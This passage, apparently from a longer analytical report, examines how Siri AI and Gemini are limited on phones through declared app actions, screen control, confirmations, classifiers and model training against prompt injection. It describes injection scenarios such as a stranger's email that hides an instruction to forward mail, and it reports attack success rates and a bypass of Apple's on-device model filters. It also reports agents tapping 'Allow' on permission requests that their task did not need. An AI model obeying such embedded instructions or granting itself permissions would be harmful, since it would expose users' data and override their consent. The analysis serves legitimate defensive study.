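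If Android confined an assistant to the apps named in a session, the recipe errand would expose ten functions instead of 200. That would be a large improvement, even though the errand wouldn't need eight of the ten. However, Google presents the session as a way to keep track of consent, and assistants can still call functions without one. The assistant also chooses which apps to name. Apps that haven't moved to the new user controls still let callers in by default, so the assistant may not need to request access to them.

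The other half of the reply, that high-risk steps need confirmation, is much stronger. A confirmation applies the user's own authority to one particular call, which Hardy's compiler had no way to do. It also works against the trifecta. If Siri asks before sending a message, the attacker loses a way to send private data out unnoticed, even though the model has read both that data and the hidden instruction. Vendors usually made a similar repair to the products on Willison's list. For purchases, deletions and messages to other people, I expect confirmation to stop most attacks in which the user can see that something is wrong.

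Confirmation does less to protect against misuse of reading. Searching a mailbox doesn't change or send anything, so there is little reason for the phone to interrupt, and by the time a confirmation appears the assistant may already have gathered the data. The user then has to notice that a friendly message to a known contact contains a line it shouldn't, or that a web address is suspiciously long. More frequent prompts would catch more of these cases, but users would also approve more of them without looking.

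Companies that run agents for a narrow purpose can use a firmer check, which compares each call with rules that a person wrote in advance and the model cannot change, such as a list of approved payout accounts. Mellafe Zuvic built a check of this kind called ScopeGate. It blocked all 29 unauthorised attempts that an attacking model made over 40 rounds while learning from each refusal. A shop can write such rules because its agent does a few predictable jobs, but a phone's owner would need new ones for every errand, so confirmation is the nearest substitute.

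Alternatively, software could work out each task's limits from the user's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes two research systems that do this: AgenTRIM, which filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives permissions from the wording of the task. Both would bring the assistant's access during the recipe errand much closer to the two functions it needs. But requests are often ambiguous, and an attacker who can influence the prompt may obtain wider limits than the user intended. Limits that are too narrow make the assistant refuse things the user asked for. The paper therefore recommends measuring false refusals, delay and the burden on users alongside the share of attacks prevented.

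## The case for safeguards in the prompt and the model

Phone makers are already shipping assistants, but software that works out limits from each request is still a research topic. One response is to let the assistant hold more authority than any single task needs and focus on keeping the model from misusing it. Engineers train the model to ignore instructions in other people's text, screen that text before the model reads it, and tell the model to ask the user before it does anything serious. Neither Apple nor Google relies on these safeguards alone. Google seems to rely on them most where Gemini operates apps through their screens.

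### Why rely on the model

The strongest reason to put safeguards in the model is that they are supposed to cover more than declared actions. The operating system can check a call to a declared action, but many things people want done have no declared action, particularly on Android. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in a stranger's message should ignore them whether the message came from a mail app's function, the personal index or the screen.

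Simple safety rules also tend to block useful errands. A rule against sending anything after reading outside text would have blocked the watch-party request from Apple's June keynote. A more permissive rule would have to allow a mention of coconut cookies in a party invitation but not a bank balance, and language models are much better than fixed rules at that kind of judgement.

Users would probably stop reading confirmation prompts if they saw too many, though neither Apple's talk nor Google's posts on its defences give evidence of how soon. Suppose a phone asked for confirmation of every step that could do harm, and a heavy user saw a hypothetical 40 prompts a day, or 14,600 a year. If an attacker caused one of them, the user would have to catch it after approving thousands of harmless ones. A model that asked for confirmation only when something looked odd would interrupt far less, but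 it would also miss some of the cases that matter.

The last reason is speed, since a company can improve a filter on its own servers without waiting for users to update their phones. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office apps. But according to Gavish, the quickest fixes are changes to the settings of deterministic rules, such as which tools may run after one another, because Google can change a setting faster than it can retrain a model. Speed is therefore a good argument for keeping safeguards on a server, but it supports deterministic checks at least as much as model-based filters.

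### What happens to a stranger's email

Suppose the stranger's "Lisa noodle recipe" email hides an instruction to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address, and the assistant's search returns that email along with Lisa's real message.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers, separate models trained on known attacks, that inspect emails and files for hidden instructions. If they find any, Gemini can leave out the suspect message and answer from the rest, or decline to answer. In *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Google warns that one malicious email may leave a request for a summary unanswered. An attacker who fails to steer Gemini might therefore still keep it from answering, which is a real but much smaller harm.

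Classifiers have to be extremely accurate because nearly all mail is harmless. Suppose one email in 100,000 carries an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of ordinary messages. For each attack it caught, it would flag about 100 harmless emails. Engineers can set it to flag fewer emails, but then more attacks get through. Google's posts give neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate for Gemini.

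If the email passes the classifier, the assistant's code can put tags around it to mark it as untrusted, a method Apple recommends and calls spotlighting. Apple's sample code for the tea app does this to every post from the public feed just before the model reads it. The change lasts for only one pass of the model, so the code has to add the tags again each time. The code adds the tags reliably, but the model may not follow them. Apple suggests adding them anyway, because some models may follow them better than others.

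Apple uses the same step in the code for redaction, which replaces sensitive details with a placeholder. Redaction also works at the prompt level, but it doesn't depend on the model's behavior, since a model can't leak a card number it never received. But assistants need private details to be useful. Code that hid every address would stop the assistant from ordering groceries for delivery to the user's home.

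Written instructions take the least effort to add. Google surrounds fetched text with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any other commands, a method it calls "security thought reinforcement". A developer can similarly instruct the model to ask before it buys something or sends a message. These instructions are easy to revise, but the model receives them as text, as it does the attacker's instructions, and may follow the attacker's instead. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) reports that injected instructions often override defences of this kind.

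Training changes the model itself. Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers it pays for finding flaws, and public reports. Software then generates variants of each attack, which Google uses to retrain its classifiers, refine its written instructions and teach Gemini to disregard embedded commands. This method depends on a steady supply of new attacks. Phan and colleagues likewise object that trained detectors need retraining for each new style of attack.

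MINE, the paper's own method, needs no training and doesn't try to detect attacks. It favours the material most relevant to the user's question, so a hidden command unrelated to that question tends to drop out. The stranger's email would be a hard test for any such method, because its sender wrote it to match the search.

Google's layers also include ordinary code. For example, Gemini won't load images from outside addresses, which blocks the channel used in the 2025 leak from Microsoft's Copilot. This works even if the attacker's email gets past the other layers.

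### How often the safeguards fail

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Gavish describes a sensible method Google uses to measure how much a defence changes this rate. Google runs simulated attacks on Workspace features such as Gmail and Docs from start to finish on a standard set of files, once with the defence on and once with it off, and compares the results. Google also keeps some of its generated attacks out of the training data and uses them for checking.

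Gavish reports that training has made attacks succeed less often without making Gemini less efficient at normal work, but gives no rates. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether classifiers, instructions or training contribute most to stopping attacks. The test attacks are also based on ones Google already knows, so even excellent results would be weaker evidence that the safeguards can stop a new kind.

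Academic tests do measure resistance to injections, usually in small models on artificial tasks. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) trained a model with about three billion parameters, tiny by current standards, to resist injections while solving school mathematics problems. The training varied how the attack text reached the model and rewarded answers based on the legitimate evidence. It cut the success rate of attacks placed in retrieved documents from 65.5% to 6.1%. The trained model still solved 78% to 82% of the problems correctly without an attack.

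The results were worse across several ways of delivering the attack. Training on both retrieved documents and tool results brought the average attack success rate to 13.9%, and a larger model reached 9.4% after one pass through the training data. Mishra and colleagues also found that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% of the time in retrieved material. This considerably weakens the argument from coverage. A model that resists a command in one place may follow it in another, so a phone maker would have to train and test separately for mail, notifications, screens and the results of declared actions. An outside attacker will normally reach the assistant through retrieved material, where the attack succeeded more often.

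A rate of 6.1% is a large improvement and still leaves room for a patient attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.061$, ten emails give the attacker about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. An email that failed once will often fail again, but an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the estimate. Attackers can also practise on their own phones before emailing anyone.

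*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker that adapts from round to round. One defence, the "sandwich", puts the developer's instructions on both sides of the untrusted text, much like Google's reminders. Its leak rate was 0.4% over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277. The severity of the worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95, on a scale where 1.00 is full disclosure. The paper recommends distrusting any evaluation shorter than 50 to 100 rounds, which would probably rule out many reassuring results.

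Combining several defences that rely on a model held the worst leak to 0.10 over 5,000 attacks, while each one alone allowed a leak of 0.9 or more, but it didn't solve the problem. A filter on the model's output that didn't rely on the model prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks, so its true leak rate against similar attacks is probably below one in 5,000.

That result doesn't apply directly to a phone. Output filters work best when the developer knows in advance what must stay secret, such as a password. An assistant handles text that is fine to send to one person and harmful to send to another, and a filter would have to distinguish the two cases.

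The choice of model also matters. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both reached full disclosure within ten rounds, and Gemini's default safety settings delayed it by only one round. Anthropic's Claude took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak and never disclosed everything. This is about the best evidence for relying on models, because it shows that some are far harder to attack than others. But the experiment tested models and their default settings, and Google adds classifiers and confirmations in its own products, so the Gemini result probably overstates the danger on a phone.

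Phan and colleagues report more encouraging results for defences that require no training. One of these, MINE, balanced accuracy and security better than the others across four sets of tests, including one with injections aimed at an agent's tool calls. It was also the only defence in their comparison that remained usable when the attacker adapted fully to it.

### RSAC's test of Apple's on-device model

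One test has measured these safeguards on software that phone users already had. RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, attacked the small language model that Apple builds into its operating systems for apps to use. In *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, RSAC infers that Apple filters the model's input and output, in addition to the limits trained into the model. Over 100 random prompts, the attack got past all of these safeguards and made the model produce output the attacker chose 76% of the time.

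Based on 100 trials, the true success rate for that attack is probably between 67% and 83%. RSAC reported the flaw to Apple on October 15, 2025, and Apple strengthened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice. RSAC does not report a success rate for the updated versions, and according to AppleInsider, Apple has not publicly explained what it changed.

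RSAC attacked the model that apps call through the Foundation Models framework and did not test Siri's use of declared actions. Apple released Siri AI almost a year after receiving the report. In the published example, the attack made the model insult the user. RSAC argues that an attacker could also manipulate any data the compromised app can reach, such as health records in a fitness app, but its account doesn't demonstrate this. The account also doesn't address whether an attacker who deceived Siri could get a harmful action past the risk evaluation and confirmation in iOS.

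RSAC's estimate that 100,000 to 1 million people were exposed is rougher than the success rate. The researchers counted App Store reviews of apps that used the model and assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

The test is therefore good evidence about filters and trained limits, but almost none about App Intents. It is also relevant to the argument about speed. Apple's model runs on the phone, and the fix came in an operating system update, so people who hadn't installed the update stayed exposed. A filter on a server would have avoided this delay, but it would have required sending more of the user's data there.

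### Does Gemini have to ask before it buys something?

A phone assistant may request confirmation because the model was trained or instructed to, or because the system won't continue until the user answers, as iOS does once it has classified an action as risky. The two kinds of request can look identical on the screen, but if an attacker manipulates the model into skipping its request, only the system's requirement still holds the action until the user answers.

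Google's descriptions of Gemini's purchase alerts vary in strength. *Android’s Agentic Future* describes Gemini as "designed to require user confirmation before making purchases", while McCullough describes it as designed to "alert" users. Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, is the most cautious. It describes how Gemini "may pause" so that the user can finalise a transaction and "aims to ask" before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address. Google lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini could make, and warns that a malicious instruction could lead it to place an order without the user's confirmation.

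Google doesn't explain how the alerts in screen control work. But if Android blocked every purchase until the user approved it, that last warning would be unnecessary. The model is therefore most likely supposed to request the alerts itself, perhaps with other software detecting payment screens.

When an assistant calls a declared action, the system receives the action's name and can look up whether it is risky. When an assistant taps a point on the screen, the system receives only a position, so something has to work out that the button there places an order. A model can usually do this, as could a second model checking the first. Ordinary code would need separate rules for each shopping app, and those rules would break whenever the app changed its layout.

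Google can enforce confirmations where it has named operations. Gavish classes user confirmation in Workspace as a deterministic defence, which a central policy engine controls along with the rules on tools and web addresses. In Google's 2025 example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it found and waits for approval. A user who has seen Gemini reliably ask before deleting events could easily assume it must also ask before ordering a pizza.

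Gemini normally stops before checkout, and an example notification from Google prompts the user to complete a prepared order in the DoorDash app. This is a good arrangement if Gemini always stops there. But if the model decides when to stop, a misread button or a hidden instruction could lead it to place the order itself.

Google calls monitoring by the user the most important protection while Gemini uses screen automation, and it holds users responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. Relying on monitoring fits poorly with one of the main reasons for leaving safeguards to the model, which is that people may be too busy to read confirmations. Those people are unlikely to watch a whole grocery order, particularly since Gemini works in the background so that they can do something else.

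### Apple's order of defences

Apple advises building deterministic measures first and adding the weaker, probabilistic ones on top. In the talk, its reason for considering the probabilistic ones is that models are improving quickly. Apple doesn't specify which of the measures it used in Siri AI. *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, a post on Blake Crosley's blog, paraphrases a recording of another Apple session in which engineers described using both kinds in Siri AI, the Safari browser and the Xcode programming tool. Apple published no transcript of that session, so the account is only moderately reliable.

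Let $p$ be the chance that a hidden instruction gets control of the model, and let $q$ be the chance that the user then approves the harmful action by mistake. If the system enforces the confirmation and the two failures are independent, the attack succeeds with probability $pq$. Taking $p$ as the 6.1% from Mishra and colleagues, and supposing the user wrongly approves one bad request in five, that is about 1.2%. If the model itself decides whether to ask, an attacker who controls it can also tell it to skip the question, and the probability rises back towards 6.1%. A written instruction to ask the user therefore protects much less against an attacker than against honest mistakes.

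Even with an enforced confirmation, $q$ isn't fixed. An attacker who controls the model can choose an action that looks harmless on the confirmation screen, and frequent confirmation requests make mistakes more likely. Safeguards in the model can help by letting the system ask less often, provided that ordinary code still requires confirmation for payments and deletions.

Operating system checks don't protect against some attacks. If a stranger's email makes the assistant tell a patient that the clinic has cancelled tomorrow's appointment, the assistant has called no action and sent nothing out, so iOS and Android have nothing to confirm or refuse. The patient misses the appointment, and only the classifier and the model's resistance to the email's instructions could have prevented the false summary.

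## Can an assistant act in an app that declares nothing?

An assistant can do this on some Android phones. If the clinic from the earlier example declares no actions, Gemini has nothing to call through the intent framework. But it might still press the "Cancel appointment" button in the clinic's app through Computer Control, Android's framework for screen control. Whether Gemini may do so depends on Google's list of permitted apps and the user's consent, and declaring no actions doesn't affect either.

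### How an assistant operates an app through its screen

Screen control works as a loop. According to Google's page on Computer Control, the assistant takes a screenshot of the app, its model works out the next step, and the assistant sends a tap, a swipe or some text. To cancel an appointment, the model might find the "My appointments" tab in the first screenshot, Thursday's appointment in the next, then the "Cancel" button, and finally the "Yes" in a confirmation box.

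A declared action returns a result or an error, but a tap returns nothing, so the assistant must judge from the next screenshot whether it worked. This makes tapping slow. The developer utzcoz, who analysed Android's source code in March 2026, found that the system waits two seconds after a tap, and three after opening an app, before it reports that the screen has settled. Opening the clinic's app and tapping four times would therefore take at least 11 seconds, not counting the model's computation.

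Mistakes also add up over a long task. If a model got each step right 98% of the time and could never recover from an error, it would complete a 20-step order about 67% of the time ($0.98^{20}$). Assistants can recover, though. When Siddiqui asked Gemini to order food through Zomato, an Indian delivery app, Gemini got out of a dark mode settings screen, searched for the restaurant, chose the right dish and portion size, and added a free dessert. It then stopped and left the payment to Siddiqui.

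### Where the power to tap comes from

The sandbox normally stops one app from pressing buttons in another. According to *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026), Android agents get this ability through system access that the phone's manufacturer builds in, the accessibility interface, or a developer connection.

The accessibility interface exists for people who have trouble seeing or touching a screen. A screen reader uses it to get a structured list of the text and buttons in an app. If the user switches it on for other apps, they can read and operate much of what appears on the phone. Malware depends on the same access, and heise online's *Android* names the Anatsa banking trojan as an example. The developer connection, Android Debug Bridge, lets a computer send commands to a phone, including taps, once the owner has turned on the developer options. Independent agents mostly use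 one of these two routes because they have no access to the manufacturer's own.

Google's early prototype also used the accessibility interface. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) describes a demonstration of Project Astra, an experimental assistant that recorded the screen and sent its taps through that interface. Google played parts of the video at double speed. The assistant occupied the whole phone while it worked, so an incoming call or an alarm could disrupt it.

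Computer Control avoids this by running the app on a virtual display in the background, so the user can keep using the phone. An assistant needs a special permission to use it, which Android gives only to apps signed with a certificate it recognises. The phone must be unlocked when a session starts. The assistant can name up to six apps for a session and can run only one session at a time. Android then asks the user to approve.

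These checks are deterministic, and they are stricter than the AppFunctions checks about who may use the service. They don't cover individual actions, though, so Android checks whether Gemini may operate the clinic's app but not whether it may cancel an appointment there. As utzcoz found, the code for Computer Control and the code for AppFunctions don't refer to each other. Android therefore never compares a tap with the app's declared actions, and switching off the function for cancelling appointments doesn't disable the cancel button.

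### From six apps to 114

Google planned AppFunctions and screen control as a pair. In February 2026, McCullough promised that screen control would handle what AppFunctions didn't cover, with "zero code" from developers. The preview covered food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and Korea, on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones. Besides the purchase alerts, users would get notifications and a live view of each task, and could take over at any time. McCullough wrote that Google wanted to extend this to more users, developers and manufacturers in Android 17.

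Google has since done much of that. Siddiqui reports that the feature began in March with six apps: Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. In July, Google announced that it was expanding support to more than 40. In November, eight additions in two days brought Google's list to 114, and phones running a test version of Android had 20 more. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the beta had reached adults in the UK, India and Japan who own a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26.

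The list now has new kinds of app too, including Outlook, Teams, Slack and Evernote, although Siddiqui found that some listed apps, Outlook among them, don't yet work with Gemini's automation. A food delivery app mostly exposes the user's address and money. A messaging app such as Slack contains private conversations, text that other people wrote and a way to send messages, so it has all three parts of Willison's trifecta on its own. If Gemini starts to operate these apps, one misread message could do much more damage than a wrong food order.

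Android 17 also gave employers some control over automation. According to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* (2026), Android 17 blocks automation by default inside a work profile, the area that an employer manages on an employee's own phone. On phones that the company manages entirely, automation is on unless an administrator turns it off. The work profile doesn't protect Slack if an employee installs it in the ordinary part of a personal phone.

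### Who can say no

Google's documentation describes no way for a developer to stop Gemini from tapping through an app. In its guide to these features, Google tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, but that with Computer Control "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control", meaning the assistant installed by the phone's manufacturer.

For app $i$, let $A_i$ be the actions it declares and $S_i$ everything a user can do through its screens. What the assistant can do in the app is then roughly

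$$D_i = \begin{cases} A_i \cup S_i & \text{if Google lists the app and the user allows it} \\ A_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Most declared actions repeat something the app already offers on screen, so $A_i \cup S_i$ is usually close to $S_i$. Declaring fewer actions in a listed app therefore takes almost nothing away from the assistant. In an unlisted app, the assistant is still limited to declared actions, but only because Google hasn't added the app yet. Siddiqui found that Gemini couldn't operate Swiggy and Zepto, two Indian rivals of apps on Google's list.

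Google's list blocks some abuse. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a counterfeit of a listed app doesn't qualify. Some listed companies may have agreed to be included, since McCullough described working with a small set of developers. But Google hasn't published the list or explained how apps are added or removed.

Google tells developers that automation benefits them because it can bring customers who are ready to buy and requires no engineering work. Some developers will agree, but others earn money from advertisements and suggestions that people see as they browse, and may not want an assistant to skip them.

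Users have more control than developers. Google's help page describes three settings for the screen automation permission: always allow, ask every time, and do not allow. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reports that asking every time was the default in the test version, and that the permission applied to Gemini as a whole. Google has promised to let users turn automation on for individual apps in the settings "later this year". According to Android Authority, it has also promised Android Halo, an indicator that would show when an agent is working in the background.

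A developer can still make some parts of an app harder for an assistant to operate. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) recommends protections that Google built mainly against malware, including FLAG_SECURE, a setting that an app can apply to a window. Google says the flag blocks screenshots and keeps the window off insecure displays, such as a television during casting. It might prevent Gemini from seeing the window, because Computer Control depends on screenshots and Google compares its virtual device to casting. However, Google doesn't address how the flag affects Computer Control, and utzcoz describes the session's display as trusted, so Android may treat it differently from a television. The flag would also stop patients from taking screenshots of their own appointments.

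Another protection, new in Android 16, lets an app mark content as sensitive so that malware can't read it through the accessibility interface. It may not help against Computer Control, which works from pictures. Asking for a password or fingerprint before a serious step is probably more dependable. According to Google's help page, Gemini hands control to the user when a password is needed. If the clinic's app asked for one before every cancellation, a deceived model couldn't finish without the patient's help, but patients would also have to enter the password whenever they cancelled an appointment themselves.

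According to Google's help page, screen automation doesn't work on apps that are available as Connected Apps, and Gemini uses the connection instead. A clinic that joined could therefore replace open-ended tapping with a set of operations it had chosen. If the rule stays as it is, an app that offers Gemini no operations could be more exposed than one that offers a few. The page lists no similar exemption, though, for apps that declare AppFunctions.

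### How Chinese apps resisted the Doubao assistant

A company with enough users can refuse an assistant without help from the operating system. In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of a phone assistant built on its chatbot, Doubao. The assistant came on a ZTE phone and used system access to operate other companies' apps through their screens, much as Gemini does.

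Within days, users reported trouble logging in to WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, on these phones. ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, and soon afterwards restricted it in banking and payment apps and in some games. The assistant was still technically able to tap, but a service can refuse logins that look automated or come from a particular model of phone, and the assistant is of little use if that locks its user out of WeChat.

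This kind of refusal is blunt, because WeChat's login checks affected the phone's owner as well as the assistant. A small clinic has neither the staff to detect automated taps nor the market power to make a phone maker back down. Google's list of approved apps may partly reflect the same pressure, because it lets Google avoid disputes with companies that object.

### Tapping on iPhones

Apple describes Siri AI as acting in other companies' apps by running the actions those apps declare. iOS has no public interface that lets one third-party app tap inside another. The Shortcuts app adds little, since a shortcut mainly combines declared actions or opens links that an app chooses to handle. If Siri AI has no other route, a clinic that declares nothing on iOS has kept Siri from cancelling appointments in its app. For actions, then, the iPhone comes much closer to complete mediation than a Galaxy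 S26 does.

Another device can still operate an iPhone. Apple's developer tools can tap through an app on a connected phone during testing, and iPhone Mirroring lets the owner click and type in a window on a Mac that shows the phone. An AI agent controlling the Mac could in principle use that window too. Both methods need a second device that the owner has set up, so they don't let an assistant on the phone itself do anything more.

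The clinic's website is a more practical way around the app on either system. Google's help page points users to Gemini Agent for tasks in a live web browser, and an assistant that can operate a browser can press the website's "Cancel" button. A company that wants to withhold an action from assistants therefore has to withhold it on its website too.

### Agents that answer permission requests

A permission dialog protects a phone only if the right person answers it. An agent that can tap the screen can also tap "Allow", so the program that the dialog is meant to restrain may approve the request itself.

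In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), researchers in China and Japan tested how well AI models handle permission requests. They gave four models (ByteDance's Doubao, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen) 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps. At the third step of each task, a pop-up asked for a permission. The requests came in four levels, from necessary ones to ones that were both sensitive and irrelevant to the task. For a user who wanted to set an alarm, the Clock app's request to send notifications was necessary, because the alarm wouldn't go off without it. The app's request to use the microphone, so that the user could stop alarms by voice, was unnecessary. The researchers tested each model on every task at every level, for a total of 1,072 trials.

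The researchers expected a careful agent to refuse the unnecessary requests or leave them to the user. Three outside experts judged the pop-ups without seeing the models' answers, and pairs of them agreed 95.8% of the time on whether to allow a request.

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the pop-up the same and varied only the task and the name of the app that was asking. The apps were Calendar, which comes with the phone, and PiMusic, a third-party music player. The table shows how often each model tapped "Allow".

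| Model | Calendar task, Calendar asks | Calendar task, PiMusic asks | PiMusic task, Calendar asks | PiMusic task, PiMusic asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Gemini | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| All four | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 9 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

During the Calendar task, every model refused PiMusic every time. But the models approved the same request 26 times out of 32 when it carried Calendar's name, so they were responding much more to the name on the request than to whether the task needed the permission. With eight trials in each cell, the differences between individual models are only suggestive. Gemini's result in the third column still stands out, because it granted Calendar's request every time while working in a music app.

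Better instructions helped some models, though unevenly, and sometimes made them refuse permissions that the task required. The researchers suggest separating the job of approving permissions from that of carrying out the task.

Android already does this for Gemini's screen control. According to utzcoz, a Computer Control session always blocks the system component that displays permission dialogs, so the assistant can't tap "Allow" there. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether Gemini could grant Android permissions on a Galaxy S26. It is more relevant to agents that use a developer connection, and to consent boxes that apps draw themselves. If a restaurant's app asks to save a card or to share an order history with partners, Android treats the button like any other, and Gemini's own safeguards would have to recognise what tapping it would agree to.

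### Agents that read the accessibility interface

The text in an app can also mislead an agent that operates it. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, that read apps mainly through the accessibility interface. They ran each with two models that anyone can download, Gemma4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. The agents had harmless tasks, such as summarising a grocery list or the day's calendar, while other text on the phone contained instructions to look up the device's build number and include it in the answer. That text appeared in places such as notifications, web pages, calendar entries, notes and contacts.

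An attack counted as successful only if the agent finished the detour and revealed the number, so the success rates leave out agents that started the detour but never finished it. The researchers labelled 420 trials by hand from the full logs. Attacks on MobileRun succeeded 82.2% of the time with Gemma and 54.4% with Qwen, while attacks on Mobile-Use succeeded 75.0% and 15.0% of the time. The choice of model mattered a great deal. The comparison between frameworks is less exact, because MobileRun ran in more configurations and faced one attack that doesn't exist for Mobile-Use.

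Qian and colleagues found a different weakness in six open-source agents. A malicious app with no sensitive permissions could get an agent to act in another app, for example to send a text message or delete files.

These are research agents, and neither team tested Gemini's screen automation on a phone. Computer Control has several protections that should help. It runs apps on a separate display and can confine a session to the apps the assistant has named, and Google adds classifiers and confirmations that the research frameworks lacked. Google also says its automation loop works from screenshots, so invisible text that exists only in the accessibility data shouldn't reach Gemini that way.

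Google may also close the accessibility route to many independent agents. Android Authority reported that a 2026 test version of Advanced Protection Mode, Android's optional stricter security setting, blocks apps that aren't accessibility tools from using the accessibility interface. Agents like MobileRun would probably stop working on phones with the setting turned on, unless they used a developer connection.

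The risk from visible text is more likely to carry over. A screenshot of a delivery app can include restaurant descriptions, customer reviews and messages from drivers, any of which could contain the kind of malicious instruction that Google's help page warns about.

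## Do declared actions limit what the assistant can read?

Declared actions do not limit what the assistant can read, because neither iOS nor Android requires it to call one each time it reads an app's data. The clinic's test results, which no declared action returns, can still reach the assistant through the phone's index, the screen or a notification.

For app $i$, let $Q_i$ be the data that its declared actions return, $I_i$ its content in the personal index, $V_i$ whatever it is displaying, and $M_i$ the text of its notifications. The assistant can then read up to

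$$R_i = Q_i \cup I_i \cup V_i \cup M_i.$$

The developer's list of actions determines only $Q_i$. The other three terms have their own defaults and settings, and the developer has much more control over some of them than others.

### What apps put in the index

Apple uses the term "entity" for a piece of app content that a developer has described to the system, such as a playlist, a message or a calendar event. A developer can add entities to Spotlight, the iPhone's search system. In some types of app, Siri can then find them by meaning as well as by exact words.

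This route lets developers control what to withhold. A sample music app from Apple indexes playlists but not songs. When Siri needs a song, it sends the app a structured search, and the app's own code picks what to return. The clinic could likewise index appointments but not test results. Answering searches on demand is more careful than indexing, since the app can refuse a query. Once content is in the index, the app mainly has to keep it current. Apple tells developers to delete entries when people remove the content. If an app doesn't, Siri may still be able to find a deleted note.

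Apple decides what its own apps contribute. *Hey Siri, How Do I Limit AI Data Access?* (2026), a newsletter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that Siri AI by default searches Notes, Messages, email and other Apple apps to answer a question. It includes other companies' apps only if their developers integrate with Spotlight. In July, Lovejoy's *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (2026) reported that the only examples so far came from electric car apps, where Siri could look up the remaining battery. A colleague of Lovejoy's who tried it with his own car got no result.

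So most of what Siri could search at first was in Apple's apps, where many people also keep their most private material. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, lists what Apple's October update added to what Siri can search: photos attached to messages, the attendees of calendar events, voicemails, Safari history and the Reading List. Siri AI can now also recall past conversations. An existing user's assistant could therefore read considerably more after the update, even if no app had declared a new action.

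### What Siri sees on the screen

Siri can read an app's screen without any work from the developer. Apple says that when someone starts a request, Siri understands the text on display, but only "exactly what's in the pixels". If the screen shows an album's tracks without naming the artist, Siri may not be able to identify the artist.

Developers can give Siri more context by attaching entities to parts of the screen, so that it can act on a request such as "play the third one". In lists, Siri can also find items that the user selected and then scrolled out of view. Apple's talk for developers presents no tools that give Siri less context.

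In one developer's experience, Siri's screen reading depended only loosely on what the app declared. In *Siri AI’s onscreen awareness can’t understand an AppEntity without a schema?*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a hiking and cycling app describes trying to let people ask Siri about a workout in progress. The developer defined an entity holding the workout's data and linked it to a screen with several tabs. Siri correctly read "Distance: 0.21 mi" and "Remaining Distance: 0.14 mi" from the visible tab, but it couldn't report the heart rate or average speed, which were on other tabs. The developer saw that the system had run the app's query for the entity, yet Siri seemed to answer from the screen alone.

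The developer suspected that Siri ignored the entity because it didn't adopt one of Apple's schemas. That is plausible, since both entity definitions in Apple's talk adopt schemas, and the developer found that Siri wouldn't directly run custom intents without one either. But a mistake in the app or a bug in new software could produce the same result, and this is one person's observation of one app. Apple doesn't appear to have answered the question, and nobody seems to have published a second test.

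Apple independently confirmed in its talk that Siri can read displayed text that the developer never annotated. The post is the only source for the claim that Siri ignores declared data without a schema, but that claim doesn't affect whether declared actions limit what Siri can read.

This is harmless for most apps, but some display sensitive information. In the forum thread *Can I prevent Siri from "seeing" specific parts of my app?*, a developer asks what a password manager should do if Siri summarises a screen with a password on it and sends the content off the device. The developer had looked at a label for sensitive views and a signal that something is capturing the screen, but neither seemed to apply. The signal offers limited protection even for ordinary screen recording. According to an answer in another thread, *App Review Guidelines 2.5.1 / 2.5.2*, it arrives around the time the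 capture begins, so whatever was on screen at that moment is already in the recording.

iOS also has no public equivalent of Android's screenshot-blocking FLAG_SECURE. The password manager's developer can still keep each password hidden until the user taps it. That shortens the time during which Siri could read it, at the cost of an extra tap for everyone.

Android users decide whether Gemini can read the screen by turning "Use screen and app data" on or off. According to anoni.net, the option stays on until the user turns it off and applies to every app. As with Computer Control, FLAG_SECURE may not stop Gemini from reading an app's screen.

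### Notifications

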